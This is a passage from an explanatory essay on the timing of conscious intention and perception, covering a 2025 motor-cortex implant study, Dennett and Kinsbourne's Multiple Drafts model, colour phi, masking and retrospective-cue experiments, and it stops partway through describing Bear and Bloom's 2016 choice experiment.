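In most people, intentions and movements come too close together to separate. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that could separate them in a 27-year-old man with a spinal cord injury who couldn't move his hands. He had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his primary motor cortex, the last stage in the cortex before signals go to the spinal cord. A computer detected when he intended to close his hand, then stimulated his forearm muscles to close it. A tone followed 300 milliseconds later. The researchers could leave out the movement or the tone, or close his hand when he had not intended it. On each trial, he used a clock like Libet's to report the time of one event.

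When he intended to move but the computer left his hand still, firing in his motor cortex clearly increased an average of only 14 milliseconds after the time he gave for his intention. The pattern held when the researchers randomly shifted each of his reports by up to about 120 milliseconds, so they treat that as the uncertainty. They conclude that activity in this area largely coincides with the experience of intending, whereas activity in the frontal areas Fried studied comes well before it.

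But the man's reports were badly biased. On average, he placed his movements 455 milliseconds too early and the tones 512 milliseconds too early. If he also dated his intentions 455 milliseconds too early, he became aware of them about 440 milliseconds after the firing increased. That delay would be longer than the one Libet found, even though the man's uncorrected reports matched the increase in firing.

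Such a match isn't a reliable sign of accuracy, as another result from the experiment shows. When the researchers lined up the recordings with the times he gave for movements he hadn't intended, firing increased 7 milliseconds after the reported time. That match is even closer, yet he generally reported movements hundreds of milliseconds before they happened.

Noel and colleagues acknowledge the bias and suggest it may come from his injury or from more than five years of using the implant. He was accurate about the interval between events, placing the tone 314 milliseconds after the movement when the true gap was 300. He also placed his intention 71 milliseconds before the movement, so the order of his reports may be more trustworthy than the times. But the time he reported for his intention was about 200 milliseconds earlier when his hand stayed still. The intention came before the computer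 withheld the movement, so withholding it seems to have affected his later report.

The researchers also looked for individual neurons that tracked his reports. Of 66 neurons recorded on the first day, eight had firing rates in the second before the movement that varied with when he said the intention began. About three would pass that test by chance. Other analyses of data from the same implant gave different times. Fitting a curve to single trials put the change in firing 108 milliseconds before the reported intention. The signal from the computer that detected his intentions began to separate intended from unintended movements 1,100 milliseconds before the hand closed, well before the intention he reported. So even with electrodes in the right place, researchers have to choose which change in activity to compare with W. The findings are also correlations from one man with an unusual way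 of moving.

### When the brain signal helps to produce the report

A correlation between W and a brain signal may arise because the signal helps to produce the report. *Tuning into the brain* (2025) argues this about the readiness potential, based on five earlier experiments by the same researchers. They argue that the potential is one of the last stages of brain activity before a movement, so it is useful information for someone who has to say whether or when they intended to move. They suggest that in some experiments it may even trigger the report. A person watching for any sign of an urge might take a random rise in activity for the urge itself.

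This could reconcile some of the conflicting results. People might use the readiness potential when the task directs their attention to it, and use beta power, elapsed time or the movement itself in other tasks. But if the source of the report can change with the task, the explanation is hard to test unless it also predicts which source people will use.

It also limits what a correlation can tell us about accuracy. As before, let A be the true time of awareness and *e* the error in reporting it, so that W = A + *e*. For the time B of any brain event,

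covariance of B and W = covariance of B and A + covariance of B and *e*

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. If someone dates every intention 300 milliseconds too late, *e* is constant and the last term is zero. W then covaries with the brain event exactly as much as an accurate report would. If the brain event affects the report itself, the last term isn't zero, and W can covary with the event even if the time of awareness does not.

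A reliable link between W and a brain signal from before the movement would still be evidence that people don't make up the time entirely from what happens afterwards, because their answers would carry some information about their state before they moved. Haggard and Eimer's result and the eight neurons in the implant study suggest such a link, but neither is strong enough to establish it. To use the link to work out when awareness began, researchers would also need to know how long after the signal awareness begins, and so far they can estimate that delay only from the reports.

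## The argument that the brain has no single moment of awareness

Anyone who claims that W, the reported time of the intention, is 100 milliseconds too late assumes that awareness of the intention began at some particular time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne doubted this. In *Time and the Observer*, published in 1992, Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that below a few hundred milliseconds, the question of exactly when something became conscious may have no answer. Their argument goes roughly like this:

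1. The brain works out the features of a single event in different places and at different times. In vision, it registers that something has appeared, then its shape, and later its colour, which it handles in a separate pathway.
2. No one place in the brain receives all the results.
3. One signal arrives before another only relative to a destination. Signal A may reach one area ahead of signal B and reach another area behind it.
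4. Arrival times therefore can't settle when a content became conscious, or which of two contents came first, unless something makes one destination the one that counts.
5. Nothing does, and the processing of one event can take several hundred milliseconds. Within that period, there may be no fact about exactly when the content became conscious.

The problem disappears over longer periods. Someone watching distant fireworks sees the burst before she hears it, and the order is not in doubt because the sound takes far longer to reach her than any signal takes to cross her brain.

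### Choosing a finish line

Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrate the third step with a calculation by Ernst Pöppel. Light travels faster than sound, but the brain takes longer to process it. People react to sounds 30 to 40 milliseconds sooner than to lights, about the time sound takes to travel 10 metres. Pöppel concluded that a light and a sound from a source 10 metres away become available to the brain at the same time.

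That figure is calculated with the press of a button as the end point. In the experiments on flashes and sounds described earlier, the flash had to come about 60 to 80 milliseconds before the sound to seem simultaneous with it. With that judgement as the end point, the distance is 20 to 27 metres. Some of the difference may be due to the stimuli. But it isn't clear what would make any one distance the correct answer to where the light and the sound *really* become conscious together.

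Marc Jeannerod and his colleagues found that people began to respond to a stimulus at different times depending on whether they used their hand or their voice. In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) welcomed this finding as a sign that there is no single point of decision. But they noted that the hand movement matched the stimulus more naturally than the spoken answer did, so it may have needed less preparation. A different task might have reversed the result.

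### A theatre without an audience

Descartes thought that signals from the senses had to reach the pineal gland, in the middle of the brain, before the immaterial mind could become conscious of them. Few scientists now believe in an immaterial mind, but Dennett and Kinsbourne think many still picture a central place in the brain where everything comes together and a person finally sees it. They call this picture the Cartesian Theater.

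One objection to the idea of a single place in the brain where consciousness happens is that nobody has found one. The other is that the idea explains very little. If an inner observer has to watch the results of all the brain's work, we still need to explain how that observer becomes conscious of them, and a second observer inside the first would only postpone the problem.

The Multiple Drafts model is a proposed alternative to the idea that the brain has a single moment of awareness. Once some circuit has worked out that a spot is moving from left to right, no other part of the brain needs to work it out again for an inner observer. Many such results, or "drafts", exist at once, and the brain keeps revising them. Some disappear, while others affect what the person does, remembers or says. No draft is the official record of what the person experienced, and what she reports depends partly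 on when someone asks.

The phrase "no draft is more correct than another" misled some readers. Dennett and Kinsbourne explained that one draft can describe the outside world better than another, but they denied that any later report can be the correct account of what happened "in consciousness", as opposed to what happened in the brain. In *Multiple drafts*, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1995) also rejected a commentator's assumption that later drafts must be more advanced.

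The model fits the finding that intentions seem to start much earlier when measured with random tones than with the clock. If the brain keeps no definitive record of when an intention became conscious, an early interruption and a later question can easily produce different answers. This is weak evidence for the model, though, because the same gap could arise if there were a definite moment of awareness and at least one method missed it.

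### News of a battle

British and American diplomats signed a treaty to end the War of 1812 in Belgium on 24 December 1814. Fifteen days later, before the news arrived, British troops attacked New Orleans and lost heavily. Dennett and Kinsbourne use the battle to explain how the order in which signals arrive can differ from the order that people work out from them. They invent some dates and imagine a British commander in Calcutta who is waiting for letters:

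| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Diplomats sign the treaty in Belgium |
| 15 | The armies fight at New Orleans |
| 20 | News of the treaty reaches New Orleans |
| 35 | News of the battle reaches Calcutta |
| 40 | News of the treaty reaches Calcutta |

The commander learns of the battle five days before he learns of the treaty. If he went by arrival times, he would conclude that the battle came first. But the letters are dated, so on day 40 he can work out that the treaty came 14 days before the battle. He can act on that conclusion without rereading the letters in the right order or imagining the events in sequence.

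The day a letter arrives is the *time of representing*, and the date of the event it describes is the *time represented*. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that the brain can represent A as happening before B even if its signal about B came first. The time of representing still matters for action. A commander who had to decide on day 37 whether to attack an American ship would not yet have known about the treaty, however accurately the letter about it was dated.

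Nerve signals don't carry time stamps, so the brain needs another way to work out the order of events. It could subtract a standard delay from signals that always take the same route. It could also compare the contents of different signals, as a film editor without time codes can slide a soundtrack until the sounds match the pictures. The contents may then influence when events seem to happen. People underestimate the interval between two events when they believe that one caused the other. In *Temporal Binding and the Perception/Cognition Boundary*, Hoerl discusses this effect in connection with the argument.

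Real timing matters at an early stage. Some circuit has to register which position came first in order to tell leftward from rightward motion, and in rabbits, cells in the retina can do this. After that, a signal meaning "rightward" can travel through the brain at any speed without changing its meaning. Dennett and Kinsbourne think this explains a result of Robert Efron's. He found that people could easily distinguish pairs of sounds, flashes or vibrations that differed only in their order, even when the two parts were too close together in time for people to say which came first.

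### From the commander to the Empire

The example shows that events can seem to happen in a different order from the one in which information about them arrives. But it doesn't show that there is no fact about when someone becomes aware of something, because the commander learned of the battle on one definite day (day 35) and of the treaty on another (day 40). A defender of the Cartesian Theater could accept everything so far and say that an experience likewise happens at one time and represents an event as happening at another.

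In their reply to commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne ask when the British Empire, as opposed to any particular official, learned of the Treaty of Ghent. The diplomats in Belgium knew on 24 December 1814, but the Empire's army, unaware of the treaty, was still fighting in January. One can list the day each official found out, but no further fact makes one of those days the day the Empire found out. They think the same is true of a person, because she consists of the processes in her brain and is not an extra observer who receives their output.

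Their best answer for the Empire is "sometime between December 24, 1814 and mid-January, 1815". Even those limits depend on which officials count. The treaty didn't reach New York until February 11, according to the Library of America (2014), so many British officers in America presumably learned of it after mid-January.

The comparison makes the conclusion easier to understand, but it can't show that brains work this way. We have no reason to think an empire has experiences of its own, whereas a person does. Someone who believes that experience is a further fact about a brain will not accept that a list of what each part "knew" is complete.

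### The spot and the intention

Different areas of the brain represent the brightness, position and motion of the spot on Libet's clock, and these representations keep changing as the spot moves. The intention presumably involves several areas too. A scientist who wants to know when the representation of the spot coincided with the intention therefore has to specify where in the brain they coincided.

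Invented numbers can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose that the intention begins in a frontal area 300 milliseconds before the movement and affects a parietal area 80 milliseconds later. Suppose also that information about the spot's position takes 140 milliseconds to reach the frontal area and 100 milliseconds to reach the parietal area.

| Area | Intention present from (ms) | Spot's position there at that time dates from (ms) |
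|---|---|---|
| Frontal | −300 | −440 |
| Parietal | −220 | −320 |

If a student matched the two in the frontal area, she would report −440, and if she matched them in the parietal area, she would report −320. Correcting perfectly for the visual delays would give −300 and −220, which still differ. Unless we have a reason to prefer one area, we can't say which report is right.

Dennett and Kinsbourne hold that the student has to judge that the two events were simultaneous, rather than read off a coincidence that has already occurred inside her. That judgement takes time, and people rarely need to make it outside a laboratory. Libet accepted part of this view, recognising that a judgement of simultaneity can come later than the events it concerns, just as race stewards may study a photograph for minutes before declaring a dead heat. But a race has a real finish line, and Dennett and Kinsbourne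 deny that the brain has an equivalent point at which events become conscious.

They conclude that the student's judgement reveals nothing of interest about the timing of representations in the brain. That seems too strong, because a judgement can involve interpretation and still be accurate, as the commander's was. People's reports of tones in Miller's experiments were accurate on average, so any interpretation involved preserved a good deal of information about time.

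When people report the time of a tone, however, they are judging when an event outside the brain happened. The nearest equivalent for an intention may be the onset of the brain state that constitutes it, rather than the onset of awareness. W could then be a fairly good estimate of when the intention began, even if awareness of it had no exact starting time. This would help Libet's method, but W would no longer be the time of conscious awareness, which Libet wanted to measure.

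### Grey Walter's slide projector

Dennett and Kinsbourne preferred an experiment in which people didn't have to watch a clock. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter asked patients with electrodes in their motor cortex to look through slides on a carousel projector, pressing a button whenever they wanted the next one. They didn't know that the button did nothing. The electrodes picked up a burst of activity in the motor cortex, and the amplified signal advanced the projector.

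The patients were startled. They said the projector seemed to anticipate them, changing the slide just as they were "about to" press the button but before they had decided to. They then found themselves pressing it anyway and worried that this would advance the slide again.

According to Dennett and Kinsbourne, the patient's sense that the slide changed before she decided to change it could be a later interpretation of a mismatch in timing. When she decides to change a slide, her brain expects to see the result after a certain delay, and a result that comes too soon surprises her. Suppose that adding a delay of 300 milliseconds made the surprise go away. This would show that her brain expects the new slide about 300 milliseconds later than it came, but not when the decision became conscious, so it wouldn't establish that the brain activity came before the conscious decision.

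The experiment is hard to assess. The only source Dennett and Kinsbourne list is a talk that Grey Walter gave in Oxford in 1963, and they don't give the number of patients, the measured delays or how often the effect occurred. As far as they knew, he never tried adding a delay to see when the surprise disappeared. The 2025 study of a man with a motor cortex implant is better documented, and it is similar in that a computer turned cortical activity into an outside event. He judged that his intention came slightly before his hand moved. His reports show that acting on a signal from the motor cortex doesn't always make the result seem to come before the intention, but they don't refute the projector story, because the delays and the events were different.

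### Could awareness begin at a threshold?

A theory of consciousness doesn't need a central place, because a content might become conscious wherever it is, once the activity that represents it becomes strong or widespread enough. Global workspace theories, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced, are roughly of this kind. On these theories, a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. An experimenter with good enough instruments could then, in principle, measure when that happened.

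Dennett and Kinsbourne had two answers, the first of which concerns order. Suppose an instrument shows content A crossing the threshold 20 milliseconds before content B. Unless some process in the brain detects that difference, it can't affect which content the person experiences as first or how the person responds. If a process does detect it, the brain can still represent the two contents in either order, as the commander could. The crossing times therefore don't determine the order the person experiences.

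This seems right about experienced order, but it leaves open whether each crossing is the moment a content became conscious. A person might become conscious of A first and B second while experiencing them as simultaneous. Dennett and Kinsbourne's second answer deals with that possibility. They call whatever distinguishes conscious brain events from unconscious ones "property K", and suggest that K might be membership of a pattern of activity that temporarily dominates the cortex. They see no principled cutoff for how dominant the pattern has to be, or for how long, and therefore no exact moment when K begins.

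The philosopher Andy Clark objected that scientists might still discover a property with a sharp onset. Dennett and Kinsbourne replied that scientists would also need a reason to treat that property as the mark of consciousness. Suppose that activity in some network jumps at −250 milliseconds and a wider broadcast begins at −180. Both onsets could be precise to the millisecond, and we would still have to decide which one was the start of awareness. Asking people wouldn't settle the question, since their reports depend on everything that happened before they spoke.

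They gave the same reply to the journal's editor, who suggested that a thought as simple as "pink elephant now" surely occurs at a definite time. The brain has to bring together "pink", "elephant" and "now", perhaps from different areas, and it is unclear whether the thought becomes conscious as a whole or in parts. The problem also arises with colour phi, an illusion in which a spot seems to move and change colour, when one asks whether the brain makes up the motion before or after the experience.

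Evidence published since then makes thresholds more plausible than Dennett and Kinsbourne allowed. In their reply to Baars and Michael Fehling, they preferred to treat conscious and unconscious as two poles with degrees in between. But ratings in the 2007 experiment on masked digits were mostly all-or-nothing, as one would expect if contents either cross a threshold or fail to. Those ratings concern whether people saw the digit, not when they became aware of it. The line between seeing and not seeing could be sharp even if each crossing took 200 milliseconds and no single instant within that time was the moment of awareness.

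### An onset with error bars

Another reply is to accept that awareness begins gradually and give its time as a range. Dennett and Kinsbourne come close to saying this themselves. They call themselves realists about consciousness and describe experiences as real events in the brain, "clockable and locatable within the appropriate limits of precision".

Ordinary error bars express uncertainty about a true value, and more or better data make them narrower. If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, some of the range would remain even with perfect measurements, because it contains no true value. Stevan Harnad disagreed. He accepted that nobody could independently check the real time of an experience, but thought this was "a methodological problem, not a metaphysical one", so there could be a true value that we can never measure.

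It is hard to see what experiment could decide between them. Several commentators accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, which here means treating a question as meaningless because nobody can test the answer. The charge has some force, since there could be an exact moment even if neither the person nor an observer can detect it. But Dennett and Kinsbourne also argue that if an experience consists of processes spread over time, we shouldn't expect it to begin more sharply than those processes do. How convincing this is depends on whether one thinks experience consists of such processes or is caused by them.

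Their second premise may also be weaker than it sounds. In a discussion of the slogan *There is no place in the brain where it all comes together?*, Eric Thomson complains that people often confuse the anatomical claim with the psychological one. A brain with no anatomical centre could still have a single functional system spread across it, and finding an area connected to everywhere wouldn't show that awareness happens there. Libet thought that experiments had not yet excluded a single location, and Dennett and Kinsbourne conceded that the anatomical evidence against one did not refute the idea.

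The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts more of the argument but objects to how far Dennett takes it. In *Dennett on Cartesian Theater* (2007), he finds it odd to move from unclear timing at tenths of a second to the general claim that there are no definite facts about the flow of experience. By comparison, there are many facts about where the sea is even though a coastline has no exact length. Ian Phillips, in *Experience and Time*, traces the puzzle to the assumption that we can divide experience into very short, independent slices. If we can't, it may be a mistake to ask what someone was conscious of during a particular 10 milliseconds, even though there are facts about what she experienced over the surrounding second.

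There is good support for Dennett and Kinsbourne's modest conclusion that the brain works out the order people experience, and that this order need not match the order of the brain events involved. Researchers therefore can't infer when awareness began just by assuming that a report matches the timing of some signal. This doesn't imply that people have nothing to report, and Dennett and Kinsbourne don't claim that. If a student's awareness began somewhere between −400 and −200 milliseconds, with no exact onset, a report of −100 would still be at least 100 milliseconds too late.

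Whether the blur matters for Libet's result depends on its size. In his main series of spontaneous movements, the readiness potential began about 340 milliseconds before W. If the onset of awareness were spread over 200 milliseconds centred on W, all of it would still come well after the potential began. The spread would have to be nearly 700 milliseconds wide to reach back to the start of the potential. Dennett and Kinsbourne's estimate of "up to several hundred milliseconds" is too loose to rule that out, but it gives no particular reason to expect it.

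## Colour phi: a change before experience or a change in memory

When two lights flash one after the other in nearby places, people often see a single light moving between them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman wondered what would happen if the lights had different colours, and in 1976 the psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau tested this. A red spot appears for roughly 150 milliseconds, the screen stays dark for roughly 50, and a green spot appears somewhere else for roughly 150. People report seeing a single moving spot that starts out red and abruptly turns green about halfway across.

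When the spot seems to be halfway across, the green spot hasn't appeared yet. The viewer can't have guessed the direction of the movement or the new colour, because, as *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* points out, neither is predictable. The brain must therefore work out the movement and the colour change after the green spot appears, even though people seem to see them before it. Dennett and Kinsbourne used this illusion, colour phi, as one of their main examples in arguing against a single moment of awareness. It is also relevant to W, the reported time of an intention, because in both cases a later event can affect what people report about an earlier one.

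Something similar happens with touch. In the cutaneous rabbit, which Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick described in 1972, a device taps someone five times on the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm, at regular intervals. She feels the taps travel up her arm in fairly even steps, as if a small animal were hopping along it. If the device stops after the wrist taps, she feels all five at the wrist. So where she feels the second tap depends on the later taps farther up her arm. If the taps are 100 milliseconds apart, the first tap near the elbow comes 400 milliseconds after the second tap.

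### Two explanations on one timeline

Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two ways the brain could produce a false report of this kind. Stalinesque revision, named after Stalin's show trials, which presented false evidence to a real audience, happens before the experience, so the person experiences something false and remembers it correctly. Orwellian revision happens after the experience, so the person experiences one thing and remembers another. It is named after Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the Ministry of Truth rewrites the records of past events.

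Suppose, with invented numbers, that the brain takes 100 milliseconds to register each spot, and another 100 after registering the green one to work out the movement:

| Time (ms) | On the screen | Stalinesque revision | Orwellian revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red spot appears | Viewer aware of nothing new | Viewer aware of nothing new |
| 100 | Red spot still there | Brain registers red, but viewer is not yet aware of it | Viewer becomes aware of a stationary red spot |
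| 200 | Green spot appears | Viewer still unaware of the red spot | Viewer remembers a stationary red spot |
| 300 | Green spot still there | Brain registers green and begins to fill in the movement | Viewer becomes aware of a stationary green spot |
| 400 | Nothing | Viewer becomes aware of a red spot that moves and turns green | Viewer's memory changes to a red spot that moved and turned green |
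| Later | Nothing | Viewer reports a moving spot that changed colour | Viewer reports a moving spot that changed colour |

The stimuli and the report are the same under both explanations. They differ on the period from 100 to 400 milliseconds, when the viewer is either unaware of the spots or aware of two stationary ones that she then forgets.

Each explanation has a drawback. Stalinesque revision requires experience to be delayed long enough for the later event to affect it. For the rabbit, that delay is at least 400 milliseconds with the timing above, and it changes with the interval between taps. Orwellian revision needs no such delay, but it requires an experience that disappears without the person ever knowing she had it.

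### Pressing a button on seeing red

The obvious way to choose between the two explanations is to have the viewer respond before the green spot can influence her. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine asking her to press a button as soon as she experiences a red spot. They expect her to respond equally fast whether or not a green spot follows.

On the timeline above, a press at 250 milliseconds would come before her brain had registered the green spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne think that reactions like this are too fast to include a hidden wait of 200 milliseconds, given the time signals need to travel from the eye and to the hand. The press therefore can't depend on the brain's finished account of a moving spot.

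This seems to favour Orwellian revision, in which the viewer saw a stationary red spot and pressed the button, and then the green spot changed her memory. If she insists that the red spot was moving from the start, a defender of this explanation will answer that she has forgotten what she saw.

A defender of Stalinesque revision can accept the same result by saying that her brain detected red and started the press before she was aware of anything. The defender argues that people can react to something before they become conscious of it, and that instructing her to press on *experiencing* red doesn't guarantee that she will wait for the experience. On this account, she did see the spot move, but she is wrong to think that seeing it made her press.

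Both sides therefore have to say she is mistaken, either about what she saw (the Orwellian side) or about why she pressed the button (the Stalinesque side). A faster button or a more careful description from her would not settle the dispute, because it is about whether the process that started the press was conscious. Recording her brain would not settle it either, because activity caused by the red spot at 100 milliseconds could be either awareness of red or unconscious detection of it.

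### Is the difference only verbal?

Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the difference between the two accounts is only verbal. Both sides can agree about the spots, every event in the brain, the button press and everything the viewer says. They disagree only about where to draw a line between what came before consciousness and what came after it, and Dennett and Kinsbourne say that a brain with distributed processing has no such line.

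They don't say this about all revisions of memory. If someone meets a woman without glasses on Monday and on Friday remembers her wearing them, the mistake may well be in memory, because he had days to notice, mention or draw her face correctly. In colour phi, the supposed experience of a stationary red spot lasts a fraction of a second, and its only effects are ones that unconscious detection could equally have caused.

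The argument needs two assumptions: that the two explanations agree about everything observable, and that when they do, no further fact makes one of them true. Many philosophers accept the first but reject the second. An anaesthetic that prevents pain is different from a drug that lets the patient suffer and then erases the memory, and most people would care which they were given before an operation. During an hour-long operation, a doctor could look for signs of pain. Shortening the operation to 200 milliseconds would remove most of that evidence, but it isn't obvious that it would remove the difference between suffering and not suffering.

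Dennett and Kinsbourne's answer depends on denying that a person can be conscious of something without in any way taking herself to be conscious of it. In *Awareness, mental phenomena, and consciousness* (1996), Teed Rockwell separates this issue from the dispute about revision. He thinks the contrast between Stalinesque and Orwellian revision rests on a confusion about what mental phenomena are, and that one can dissolve the contrast without adopting the Multiple Drafts model. But he also thinks Dennett should accept that people can be mistaken about their own internal states. So someone could agree that the contrast is verbal and still hold that reports of intentions can be wrong.

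Dennett and Kinsbourne sometimes wrote as if there were a difference between a change before experience and a change in memory. In their 1995 reply to two commentators, they considered an "editorial" period of about 200 milliseconds, and wondered whether this was how long the brain had to change a representation before the representation had lasted long enough to join the activity that dominates consciousness. A change within that period sounds Stalinesque. They also suggested that if brain damage slowed the revision down, an earlier draft might last long enough for the patient to experience it. However, they didn't treat the period as fixed, and expected the brain to finish sooner with events it anticipated than with ambiguous ones. Their position may be that there are clear cases at either end but no sharp boundary between them.

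### The timing of metacontrast

Metacontrast is a form of masking in which a later shape makes an earlier one hard to see, even though the two don't overlap. In a standard example, a disc appears briefly, followed by a ring that fits closely around it, and people report only the ring. The second shape removes something from the report, whereas the second spot in colour phi adds something. Either the ring stopped the disc from becoming conscious, or people saw the disc and the ring erased their memory of it.

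Dennett and Kinsbourne offered a third description, in which the brain first registers that something with an edge has appeared. Before it identifies the thing, it gets good evidence of a ring but too little separate evidence of a disc, so it identifies only a ring.

One argument for preferring the Stalinesque explanation is that this description leaves out how masking depends on timing. With many displays, people see the disc easily if the ring appears at the same moment, find it hardest to see when the ring comes roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds later, and find it easier again with a longer gap. If masking occurred only because the brain had too little time with the disc alone, the disc should be hardest to see when the ring appears simultaneously.

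Interference during visual processing can explain better than memory erasure why masking is strongest at intermediate delays. Suppose the brain has a fast response to the sudden appearance of a shape and a slower response that carries its details. If the fast response takes 50 milliseconds and the slow one 120, the fast response to a ring that appears 70 milliseconds after the disc coincides with the slow response to the disc and can suppress it. A ring that appears at the same time as the disc is too early to do this, and a ring that appears 200 milliseconds later is too late.

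This is an advantage for the Stalinesque explanation, because it connects the missing disc to a mechanism we can use to make predictions. But the mechanism shows where the interference happens in visual processing, and we would still need to know that awareness comes later. Someone who thinks the disc was conscious for a few hundredths of a second could accept the same interference and claim that it cut the experience short before a memory formed. That brief experience isn't needed to explain the masking, which is a reason to drop the claim but doesn't prove it false.

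### Attention that arrives late

Later events can also help people perceive a stimulus that has already disappeared. In 2013, Claire Sergent and her colleagues showed people a striped patch so faint that they could barely detect it, then used a cue to draw their attention to where it had been. People perceived the patch better even when the cue came 400 milliseconds after the patch had disappeared.

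Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, a follow-up on which Sergent also worked, asked whether the late cue helped people see more patches or only remember them more exactly. People adjusted a pattern to match the angle of the patch, and the researchers treated their errors as a mixture:

distribution of errors = *g* × even spread over all angles + (1 − *g*) × cluster around the true angle

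The share of guesses is *g*, and the width of the cluster shows how precise people are when they don't guess. A late cue mostly reduced *g* and had little effect on the width, so on some trials people had something to report when they would otherwise have had nothing. Thibault and colleagues take this to mean that late attention can make a past stimulus conscious.

The result is evidence against the idea that the cue only sharpens a weak memory. But people may also guess because they saw the patch for an instant and then forgot it completely, and a cue that prevented this forgetting would also reduce *g*. The mixture model separates whether people have any information about the patch from how precise that information is, but it can't show whether someone who guessed never saw the patch or saw it and forgot.

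Response times might help, because a stimulus that becomes conscious late should take longer to report. *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets* describes an experiment that used sounds as late cues. The researchers expected slower responses, but people responded faster when the sound came from the same side as the target. A model fitted to the response times placed this benefit in the time people need to take in the stimulus or make the movement, rather than in the decision. The researchers think taking in the stimulus is the likelier source, and they still favour late conscious access. Like the imagined button, though, the response times did not settle the question for either side.

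Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024), in *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, also found that late cues affected detection, and that the effect was larger when the target was harder to see. The effect appeared without a prompt telling people which target to report, so it is less likely to come from a deliberate effort to hold the target in memory. They interpret it as evidence that perception and memory are continuous. If they are right, there may be only a gradual change from one to the other, with no boundary that determines which one a late cue affects, as Dennett and Kinsbourne would expect.

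### Half a second of hidden processing

The longest effects come from Michael Herzog's laboratory in Lausanne, which uses a chain of metacontrast displays. A vertical line appears in the centre, followed by pairs of lines further and further out, so that people see two streams of lines spreading apart. The lower half of the central line is offset slightly to the left or right of the upper half. As *Information Integration and Information Storage in Retinotopic and Non-Retinotopic Sensory Memory* explains, the later lines make the central line invisible, but people still see its offset in the later lines, even though these are straight.

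If a later line has an offset in the opposite direction, the two offsets combine, and people can't report them separately. Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, found that offsets combined for up to 450 milliseconds, depending on the person, and then stopped rather abruptly. Two offsets within the same window of time combined, but two that were very close together did not if one fell in the next window.

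That pattern suits a version of Stalinesque revision in which the brain collects information for a while without awareness and then produces one finished experience. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* mentions such discrete perception as a possible solution to colour phi. If the viewer perceives nothing until the green spot has appeared, she has no earlier experience that the finished one could contradict. A fixed delay would not easily explain the rabbit, which can vary in duration, but *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* (2022) describes a model in which the window of unconscious processing varies with the length of a run of striking stimuli. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, report that showing another object, such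 as a ring, during the stream doesn't close the window early.

These experiments make long periods of processing before awareness more believable than they seemed in 1992. This weakens the objection that Stalinesque revision relies on a delay invented to save the theory, even if the delay is as long as 400 milliseconds. The Orwellian alternative is that people were briefly aware of each offset and forgot it when the next one arrived. Even trained observers can't report the separate offsets, but immediate forgetting would also explain that.

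So none of these experiments can separate the two explanations on its own. Researchers would also need to know which brain event marks the start of awareness, so that they could check whether it came before or after the green spot, the late cue or the end of the window. But people also disagree about which event that is, as in the argument about thresholds.

### Revising an intention

The same contrast applies to W. Suppose someone dates her intention to −200 milliseconds when she presses a button in silence, and a late beep moves her report to −150 milliseconds.

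If the revision is Stalinesque, the beep affects her before she becomes aware of intending to press. She then experiences the intention as beginning 150 milliseconds before the press, and she reports that experience correctly. If the revision is Orwellian, she became aware of the intention at −200 and noted the clock, but the beep changed what she remembers. Her report of −150 is then 50 milliseconds too late.

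The difference between these possibilities seems to matter more here than with coloured spots. On the Stalinesque account, she becomes aware of the intention only after the beep, and therefore after the press, although she experiences it as having come first. She would then be aware of it too late to stop the press, so Libet's proposed veto would be impossible on that trial. On the Orwellian account, she was aware of the intention 200 milliseconds before the press and might have stopped it.

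But a test of whether she can stop would face the same difficulty as the button test in colour phi. If she cancelled a movement in time, a defender of Stalinesque revision could say that an unconscious process cancelled it and that she became aware of this later. To use the veto as proof of early awareness, someone would first have to show that people can't stop a movement unconsciously.

The length of the delay gives some evidence about which explanation is right. *Postdiction*, a review of illusions in which a later stimulus changes the perception of an earlier one, puts the usual limit at about 100 to 200 milliseconds. A beep 60 milliseconds after the press could fall within that limit. The tone in Matute's experiment came half a second after the press, so awareness of the decision would have had to wait more than 500 milliseconds, which is longer than even Herzog's longest window. A change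 in memory, or an inference about when the decision must have happened, better explains the late tone's effect, although nobody has measured whether intentions follow the same limits as flashes.

### An early awareness that people forget

The neurophysiologist Herbert Jasper suggested an Orwellian explanation of Libet's main finding. People might become conscious of an intention as soon as the readiness potential begins, but fail to remember the early part. In that case the brain would not have begun the movement unconsciously, and the gap of about 340 milliseconds in Libet's main series would result from a failure of memory.

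Libet's team conceded that they couldn't test the idea directly. They replied that participants had to remember only the position of the spot, but this helps less than it appears to. To report an earlier position, a participant would have to notice the intention when it first became conscious, match it to the spot, and remember the match. An awareness that leaves no memory of itself would probably leave no memory of the match either.

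Interrupting people early, before they can forget an intention, may not settle the question, because the interrupting tone may create the awareness it is meant to detect, just as a late cue may make a faint patch visible. Jasper's suggestion therefore remains possible. The main argument against it is that it adds a period of awareness that no report or action requires. Libet's own conclusion has a similar weakness, though, because people would also remember no early intention if they had been conscious of it and then forgotten it.

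### Choosing the circle that turns red

In their 2016 experiments, Adam Bear and Paul Bloom looked for this kind of illusion in people's choices. In one experiment, five white circles appeared on a screen, and people quickly chose one in their heads. After 50 to 1,000 milliseconds, one circle turned red. People then reported whether they had chosen that circle, had chosen another, or had run out of time to choose before the change.

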